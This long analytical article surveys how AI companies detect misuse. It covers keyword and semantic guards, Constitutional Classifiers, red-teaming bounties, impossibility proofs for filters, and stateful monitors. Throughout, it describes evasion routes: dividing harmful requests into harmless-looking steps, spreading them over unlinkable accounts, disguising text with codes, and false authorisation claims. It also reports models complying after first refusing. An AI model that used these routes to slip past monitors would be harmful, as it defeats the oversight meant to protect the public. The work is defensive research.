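These reports don't include enough data to calculate how often attackers divide their requests. Anthropic says it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the calculation also requires the number of accounts that divided their requests and the number that the company missed. Talos doesn't say how many logs it had or how many contained divided requests. Its sample also overrepresents careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs online.

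The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to appear vigilant, and WDBO, an American broadcaster, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out. The report includes embarrassing details, such as cases where the model refused at first and then complied, which makes it more credible on those points. But outsiders can't check the conversations.

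Undetected cases probably differ from the published ones, because a user who makes openly malicious requests alongside the divided ones is easier to detect. A user who divides the work well, never mentions its purpose and spreads it over several companies' models may leave no single company with enough evidence to identify the misuse. Users who divide their requests may therefore reveal their intent less often than the published cases suggest.

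### Ordinary questions in hindsight

On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. Police later said he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

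You can learn almost nothing about a person from a question about fireworks law. The soldier's other questions make it more worrying, but gun owners and hobbyists could ask many of the same ones. Police read his questions after the explosion, when they also had his phone and notes to explain them. Nobody has shown that a monitor with only the chat history could have identified him beforehand, or how many harmless users it would also have flagged. If OpenAI's description is right, refusing to answer might not have stopped him, since he could have searched the web.

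The same difficulty affects the companies' own cases, because investigators describe each request after working out what it was for. Anthropic reports one search that didn't start with a known offence. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 biological research efforts. Some could have had harmful uses, but most were ordinary civilian science.

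## Classifiers that judge meaning

Like a question about fireworks law, many of the requests that companies later traced to misuse contain no word worth blocking. A semantic classifier, which judges meaning, can catch more than a string filter with fewer false alarms. However, it is slower, and many classifiers still respond partly to wording.

### Keyword and semantic filters compared

Few studies test both kinds of filter on the same cases. *StepShield* (2026) does, using a test set of AI agents' behaviour in which 8.1% of the cases were rogue. A pattern-based guard flagged 86% of the rogue cases, and a language model acting as judge flagged 95.4%. But the guard also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, compared with the judge's 5.6%, so only about 9% of the guard's alerts were correct, compared with 60% of the judge's.

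Pattern filters can also lose much of their recall when the wording changes. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the attacks cut the catch rate by 15 percentage points in one category and 25 in another, and attributes both losses to the regular-expression layer.

Semantic filters also vary a lot, as a test of a Japanese assistant for export-control questions shows. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) wanted to stop people from using the assistant as a free general chatbot. They argue that keyword filters are too easy to fool but did not test one. Their hardest test cases were off-topic questions with up to five export-control terms added. A filter that admitted any question containing such a term would have let them all through.

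Both of their filters convert a question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One filter averages the embeddings of 86 genuine questions and refuses any question too far from that centre. The other learns a boundary between the genuine questions and 86 off-topic ones. With the best embedding model, the centre filter refused 98.5% of 336 off-topic questions when the researchers added one term and 100% when they added five, while the boundary filter's refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 51.5%. With a different embedding model, however, the centre filter's rate fell from 55.1% to 8.9%. The best embedding model usually took about ten times as long to run as one of the small ones.

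The study used all 86 genuine questions to build the filters, so it has no false-alarm rate measured on separate questions. This matters because extra export-control terms made the best filter refuse slightly more often, so it might also refuse a genuine question full of technical terms.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 guards on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly harmless prompts. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful:

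$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

They calculate it for harmful and harmless cases and weight the two by their numbers, so a high score on harmless prompts means few false alarms. These are some of their results:

| Guard | Attacks (SAGE) | Attacks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest) | Average delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
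| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.07 s |
| Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.05 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.897 | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.96 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.975 | 1.04 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.986 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 8.59 s |

Azure's scores are consistent with a guard that rarely flags anything. Claude caught more attacks than GPT-4o but raised more false alarms and took eight times as long. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no guard can be the safest, the most useful and the fastest at once. That may hold among the best guards, but one guard can still be worse than another in every respect. Enkrypt's product beat one from Guardrails AI on all ten test sets and was faster, though the researchers work for Enkrypt, so that result calls for some caution. None of the 22 guards was a plain keyword filter, so the study can't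 show how much judging meaning improves on matching keywords.

Classifiers that judge meaning can add serious delay. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a language model that classifies entries in security logs. Alone, the model handled 50 of 200 adversarial entries correctly. With extra checks by a language model, the system caught 189 and blocked 0.1% of harmless entries by mistake, but the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The paper also describes a string filter that runs first and can block an entry but never clear one. This is sensible because a match can be good evidence of an attack, while the absence of a match is only weak evidence that an entry is harmless.

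### How much still depends on wording

If a classifier judged only meaning, rewording a text would never change its verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that small paraphrases of a model's answer could flip a guard's verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". Newer guards seem more consistent. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), typos, changes of style and a human paraphrase changed the verdicts of every general-purpose guard at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. Translation had a larger effect on every guard whose verdicts changed at all.

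In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied how openly a request states its aim. Karne used three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, and both people and language models checked that the aim stayed the same. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Flagged when the aim was implied | Flagged when the aim was blunt |
|---|---|---|
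| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% |

The model behind the guards was also less likely to refuse the implied versions, so the guards performed worst on the requests where they were most needed. Much of this weakness doesn't show up in AUC. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 on the implied requests, yet it missed 46% of them at a threshold strict enough for ordinary traffic.

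Without changing the text, Karne then shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that normally distinguishes blunt requests from implied ones. The guard then flagged 100% of the implied requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. This is strong evidence that the guard treats explicitness itself as a sign of harm. The two 2026 studies are compatible if a paraphrase usually leaves a request about as explicit as before.

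Training can correct much of the problem. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness and on harmless requests that varied in the same way. Recall on the requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. The harmless examples were necessary because a guard trained only on the harmful ones became more likely to flag indirect phrasing in general.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

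*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, applies a similar idea on a larger scale. Its method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what users may and may not get from the model. For example, the constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one because the classifier learns from it not to block everything near a dangerous subject.

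The researchers then produce training examples in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples without changing what they mean.
4. A model generates further examples that imitate known attacks.
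5. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

Developers can fine-tune one language model to score the user's input and another to score the output, using examples generated from a set of rules. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain both models.

The output classifier can't wait for the finished answer, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token, the classifier therefore estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the service stops as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. If an answer has tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the main part of the training minimises

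$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell\bigl(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong estimates. Later in training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far, because a service that has already stopped can't undo its decision.

Synthetic examples are easy to produce, but real text may differ from them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used training data to test classifiers that judge meaning. On synthetic documents, a large model given the rules in its prompt scored an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. On real data, the small classifier worked well alone, but adding the large model as a second step made the filter useless. Adding a string match for hazardous names to the small classifier brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already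 caught most of the documents the match would flag.

### What the first red-teaming found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means attacking it so that its developer can find the weaknesses. They estimate that 183 people took an active part and spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants tried many approaches, including disguising their requests and dividing them up.

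None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The best participant answered six in full detail across all their reports. A language model graded the answers and sometimes gave high scores to long ones with little useful content, so the real leakage may have been smaller.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. The team built a second version with more examples of permitted content and smaller classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. False alarms were more common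 on chemistry questions.

The human red-teaming result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Nobody in the red-teaming programme attacked the improved version, so the first paper does not show whether a classifier can be as robust as the prototype and still tolerable to users.

The focus on universal jailbreaks also assumes that the attacker is a novice who needs help with every step of a long process and gains little from a method that fails on some of them. Someone who lacks a single fact needs only one answer, and more than 30 reports included at least a half-detailed answer to the easiest question. The classifiers therefore offer less protection against people who already know most of what they need.

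### Reading the output with its conversation

The next version had to deal with outputs that a reader can't understand without context, such as "Yes, the second one." *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had used this dependence on context to get harmful answers past the output classifier. Anthropic's new exchange classifier first scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

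Reading everything with a larger classifier took 50% more compute than the old pair. The team reduced this with two stages, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with a word list and a classifier. A small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already has to compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

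Training such a probe raises a problem with the sum above. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them later becomes harmful. Equal penalties on every token would push the estimate for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The team instead weights the penalty at token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes. In an answer with just two scores, −2 and 3, the weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The harmless opening then counts for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm counts heavily.

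The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
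| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the plain exchange classifier. If the old pair still added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

The new architecture explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the old design. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system rightly refused, so it is not a false-positive rate.

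The evidence for greater robustness rests on few discovered weaknesses. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design. If both designs were equally robust and the attempts were independent, a result at least that favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

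Nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The bounty programme had also found no fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Red-team results therefore depend partly on who takes part and how long they try.

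### What companies run now

Anthropic made its classifiers much broader when it released Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the service tells the user. This happened in under 5% of sessions.

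Most questions about biology and chemistry, harmful or not, temporarily went to the older model. This was close to filtering by topic and caused some of the same over-blocking as a word list, though a weaker answer is better than a refusal. Selected organisations could use the newer model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aims to make them take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

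Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, has the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The company still deliberately blocks some harmless uses to keep a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic also has a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. It reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples in a preliminary test, with no false alarms. The examples were synthetic, so results on real traffic could well be worse.

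OpenAI has also used two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns a subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that do. The model itself also matters. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

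### The argument that no filter can always work

Two years before the first Constitutional Classifiers, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can always recognise forbidden meaning. Their first argument concerns programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is forbidden, unless all possible behaviours are forbidden or none are.

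If a filter could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "hello", it could also determine whether any program ever finishes. We could hide a program's other output and add an instruction to print "hello" at the end, so that the modified program would print "hello" only if the original finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it finishes, so the perfect filter can't exist.

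In the second argument, Glukhov and colleagues reason that if a sentence is forbidden, an encrypted copy should also be forbidden for anyone who has the key. For any permitted text $x$ and any forbidden text $y$ of limited length, some reversible code exchanges the two, so $x$ might be an encoded copy of $y$. A filter that has only the output, and no information about which codes the reader has, must therefore forbid $x$ too. This applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

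Both proofs are valid but rely on strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They add that checking what programs do is still hard in practice, as decades of work on virus detection have shown. An operator can also refuse any program that the filter can't assess, though this sacrifices some usefulness.

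The second proof requires a model that can apply whatever code the user specifies, but models make mistakes when they do this. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised the text and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection, but the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

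According to Glukhov and colleagues, the strict version of the second proof also applies only to filters that read the output alone. It doesn't cover the exchange classifier, which considers input and output together and might be able to use a key that appears in the prompt. Undecidability is still a problem, and the user and the model may have exchanged the key where the classifier couldn't see it.

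Even where the proofs apply, they establish only that every filter will fail on something, not how often it will fail or how long it takes to find a failure. A filter that shows one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with the theorem and still makes attacks much harder. But red-teaming can't guarantee that a filter is secure, because a method that nobody found in 1,700 hours may turn up later and then spread quickly.

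The 2023 paper recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often have to manage risks they can't eliminate. Its proposals include controls on who may use which tools and data. Anthropic's separate access for vetted organisations is this kind of control, and it reduces the need to infer a user's purpose from the text.

### What one exchange leaves out

A third argument in the 2023 paper concerns divided requests, which work without any disguise. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov had used the idea in fiction, where several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent. Each robot understands its own instructions but doesn't know the others'.

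An exchange classifier also can't use evidence from another session. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests.

In other cases, no conversation contains the missing fact. The spies who used Claude Code claimed to work for security firms, and a classifier can't verify such a claim by reading it more carefully. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another recent model, Opus 5. A more sceptical model would also turn away more people whose claims were true.

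The text may be harmless, as with the cover letters in OpenAI's report on job fraud. If an honest applicant and a fraudster have identical exchanges with the model, a classifier that reads only those exchanges must give both the same score. If one in 10,000 people who send a particular request is a fraudster, the most accurate probability the classifier can give for each of them, including the fraudster, is 0.0001.

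## Monitors that read many requests together

Stateful monitors keep a record of earlier sessions, which an exchange classifier lacks. Since 2025, researchers have published three sets of test cases, which show that divided requests are hard to detect and that such a record helps a good deal when the monitor can tell which requests belong together. But even the better monitors would raise too many false alarms in real traffic for a company to check them all by hand.

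### Questions worth dividing

A test of these defences needs questions that weak models can't answer and strong models refuse. Otherwise, nobody would have a reason to split them into smaller questions. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revision of the *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* study, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a leading test of hazardous knowledge fails the second condition, because two Claude models of the time answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing.

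The researchers therefore built their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A language model wrote thousands of multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept a question only if it met three conditions:

- several strong models that would answer it agreed on the answer;
- a safety-trained model refused it;
- small models without safety training got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

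Only 50 of the biology questions passed, about 1%, so each one counts for two percentage points. Answers also count as correct when the models agree on them, so some may be mistakes that the models share.

Dividing the questions did help. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly because it refused nearly all the rest. When a small open model divided the questions and drew its own conclusions from GPT-5's replies, it got 50.6% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best of four jailbreak methods reached 18.7%. On several other models, jailbreaks worked about as well as dividing the questions.

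How much a strong model helps depends on what the other model can already answer. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, got 73% right alone, and help from GPT-5 did not raise its score. Open models have improved since then, so a test of this kind regularly needs new questions.

### A user's thirty most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the divided requests. They labelled parts of their refused questions harmful and parts of questions from the older test harmless. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, was worse at detecting single divided requests than jailbreaks, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.71. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the examples, these figures rose to 0.76 and 0.89.

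This comparison is difficult for a guard because both groups of requests concern similar scientific subjects. Most real traffic is about other things, and a guard could easily dismiss it. The scores are therefore a better guide to how a guard would treat biologists than to how it would treat traffic as a whole.

A simple stateful monitor reads a user's latest requests together, up to the number that fits in its context. This worked when half of a user's requests were harmful but failed when harmful ones were rare, because newer harmless requests pushed them out. The researchers' alternative is a user-level buffer that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. The trained guard scores how suspicious each request is, and a model reads the 30 together to decide whether to flag the user.

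| Model | AUC on one request | AUC on the user's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at judging 30 together. That makes sense if the hard part is working out what several requests have in common, which a small model trained to label single texts may do badly. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since one ranks requests and the other ranks users.

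The single-request monitor's precision fell steeply as harmful requests became rarer. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful requests, its precision was 15.6% when one request in 10 was harmful, 1.5% at one in 100 and 0.3% at one in 1,000. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even at one in 4,000.

These figures may overstate the buffer's advantage. Precision, the share of flagged users who are harmful, depends on how many harmful users the researchers put in the test. In their main experiment, each user's history had at most 400 requests. If these figures come from histories of the same length, about nine in ten of the harmful users at the rate of one in 4,000 would have had no harmful request on record. A monitor could then catch 90% of them only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would be the share of harmful users in the test. Brown and colleagues report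 that adding harmless requests could still raise false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried.

### The harm window

A monitor of an AI agent also has to act in time, because nobody can get back data that an agent has sent to a thief. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) therefore measures whether monitors raise a flag and when they first do so. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated nearly all the results of its actions, so the agent did no real harm.

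For each harmful transcript, the researchers defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the action that achieves the user's harmful goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to 68. A flag at message 14, when the agent is still preparing, is early, and a flag at message 71 is too late. For divided requests, the typical window is 10 messages long.

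The table compares four monitors that use Gemma 4 to detect divided requests. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
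| Suspicious quotations from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The history clearly helps separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the other flags came too early, and at most 3% came too late.

Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 of the early flags. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which their labelling rules deliberately exclude from the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late. Only one had no harmful content before it. Most early flags therefore look like reasonable suspicion, and a company might welcome them.

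A technicality also lowers the score of the monitor that ranks last in the final column. This monitor judges users' messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its share inside the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

In another respect, the figures in the last column are too high, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed beforehand on separate transcripts, the best monitor's share fell from 49.5% to 37.8%. The labels are also uncertain, because language models marked where each window opens. When a model from another company repeated the work on 40 transcripts, it marked the same message in 27.

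The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. All of the prompt injection transcripts contained a hidden instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged the tasks together had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action was given the same history and had an AUC of 0.985. A longer record is therefore not enough if the monitor reacts to harmful text that the agent never acted on.

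Reading a longer record also takes more compute. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each of 30 equally long messages reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once.

### Flags on refused requests

To see how monitors treat refusals, Pramod and colleagues cut short copies of 548 harmful transcripts and ended each copy with a refusal. In one version, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so it had done nothing harmful. The monitor that judged the tasks together still flagged 95% of these transcripts. The one that judged the agent's latest action flagged 47%, and the one that read only the current message flagged 28%. All three used thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts.

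The monitors made different mistakes. The one that judged the tasks together gave the refusals an average of 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because it took a refusal to help with fraud as evidence that the user wanted fraud. The other two gave the refusals the lowest possible score, but they had already flagged some of the preparation.

The researchers count all these flags as false positives. That is right if a flag is meant to stop the agent, but less clearly right if it is meant to help decide which accounts to investigate. A refused request can be good evidence of what a user wants, and the makers of the Iranian spyware toolkit that Anthropic described had left plenty of such evidence. A company could set separate thresholds for interrupting a conversation and for reviewing an account, although an honest user whom the model misunderstood could still be reviewed.

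### Agents that see one step at a time

The monitors above had the complete transcript. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, first published in June 2026) examined what happens when no complete transcript is available. Its benchmark, DECOMPBENCH, has 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage, code repositories and a chat system. A language model divided each task into steps, six on average, and the agent received each step in a new conversation. The agent could see the changes that earlier steps had made to the company's systems, but not the requests behind them.

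The researchers ran three guard models on each of the 1,522 steps separately. Llama Guard 4 rated 97.3% of them harmless, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. This tested the benchmark more than the guards, since the researchers wanted steps that were harmless in isolation. A person who labelled 150 of the steps agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time.

If a guard flags 3% of the steps in harmful tasks and its flags are independent, it has a 17% chance ($1-0.97^6$) of flagging at least one step in a six-step task. But if it also flags 3% of honest users' steps, it will flag the same share of their six-step tasks, so counting flags would not distinguish harmful tasks from honest ones.

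The agents' refusals followed the same pattern as the guards' ratings.

| Model | Refused the whole task | Refused any step of the divided task | Completed the whole task | Completed the divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
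| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more of the divided tasks than the other models and completed fewer than most. But refusals account for only 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 26% of Claude Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent tried the task and made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command to a database. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the two models' lower success to overthinking. Agents' mistakes are poor protection because they should become rarer as agents improve.

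The paper leaves testing defences to future work, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks a stateful monitor would catch. However, an organisation that runs its own agents has one advantage over a chatbot company, because all the steps change the same systems and the organisation could log those changes in one place, whichever conversation they came from.

### Requests from several accounts

A user-level buffer is of little use against someone who spreads requests over several accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that this takes effort and money, and that switching accounts may itself look unusual. A later paper led by Brown, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), describes a monitor built for this case, which groups similar requests from all of a company's users.

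An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for suspicion. The system then converts the request into an embedding and adds it to the group of earlier requests with the most similar meaning. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious conversations together. Suppose the service blocks any request that scores 0.9 or higher, and five accounts send related requests that score 0.5 each. The service wouldn't block any of the five alone, but their total of 2.5 could trigger a review.

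The researchers tested this on simulated traffic, using exercises from security competitions in place of real attacks. The system detected the divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers who attacked it reused similar text across accounts.

The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. The main tests had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real service would have far more. Grouping requests from unrelated users also creates a new kind of false alarm. If a class of students asks about the same security exercise, each student's request looks more suspicious because of what the others asked.

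Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that no monitor of this kind can solve the problem completely. Three accounts that each ask one harmless question may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers on a private computer. If the company's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat the cases alike, however good its classifier is.

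The theorem allows a useful defence in some cases. If honest users ask a certain kind of question from long-standing accounts and attackers ask it from new ones, a monitor can treat the new accounts with more suspicion. But if honest users also ask it from new accounts that look the same, the monitor can increase protection only by blocking more honest users. Even in the first case, the monitor loses its advantage if an attacker can try again after being blocked.

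Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. None of the policies stopped the attacks when allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The result assumes an attacker with a supply of accounts that the company can't link to each other. The cases that companies have published show that many real attackers are less careful.

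The paper concludes that a defence needs evidence or controls from outside the chat, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or limits on how people can use the answers. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest stronger checks on identity or payment, and point to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Such checks would exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents or a card, and others who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

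These monitors also cover only one company's requests, so they don't help when a user spreads requests over several companies. The companies could pool their users' histories, but then many more people could read them. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about one account exposed much less, but a company can send a tip only once it suspects somebody.

### A hundred thousand false flags

How many flags somebody has to check depends on how rare misuse is. Assume that one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%. These rates are close to those of the whole-history monitors in the table above, but the one in 10,000 is only an assumption, since no company has published the true figure. In a million transcripts:

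| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. At five minutes per flag, review would take a person about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 working days. A regular user with 50 harmless transcripts would also have a 99.5% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors were independent.

For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The monitors tested so far have much higher rates. Pramod and colleagues set a loose limit of 10%, which most of their monitors could meet. They also tried a 2% limit with Gemma 4's three main monitors on both divided requests and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations, no threshold met this limit, because the monitor gave its highest scores to too many harmless transcripts.

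A second monitor that reads only the flagged transcripts can remove most of the false flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 true flags and 1,000 false ones, which a small team could review. But this assumes that the second monitor is as accurate on transcripts the first wrongly flagged as it is on other harmless ones. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will keep many more of the false flags.

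### Stored histories and the people who read them

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that a high AUC doesn't make one ready to control real traffic. A stateful monitor requires more surveillance than a per-message one because it has to store what people wrote. A monitor that can combine someone's requests to detect a hidden purpose could as easily combine the tenant's remarks about the castle, the gun and the tram to find the city. A thief, an employee or a government that obtained the record could do the same.

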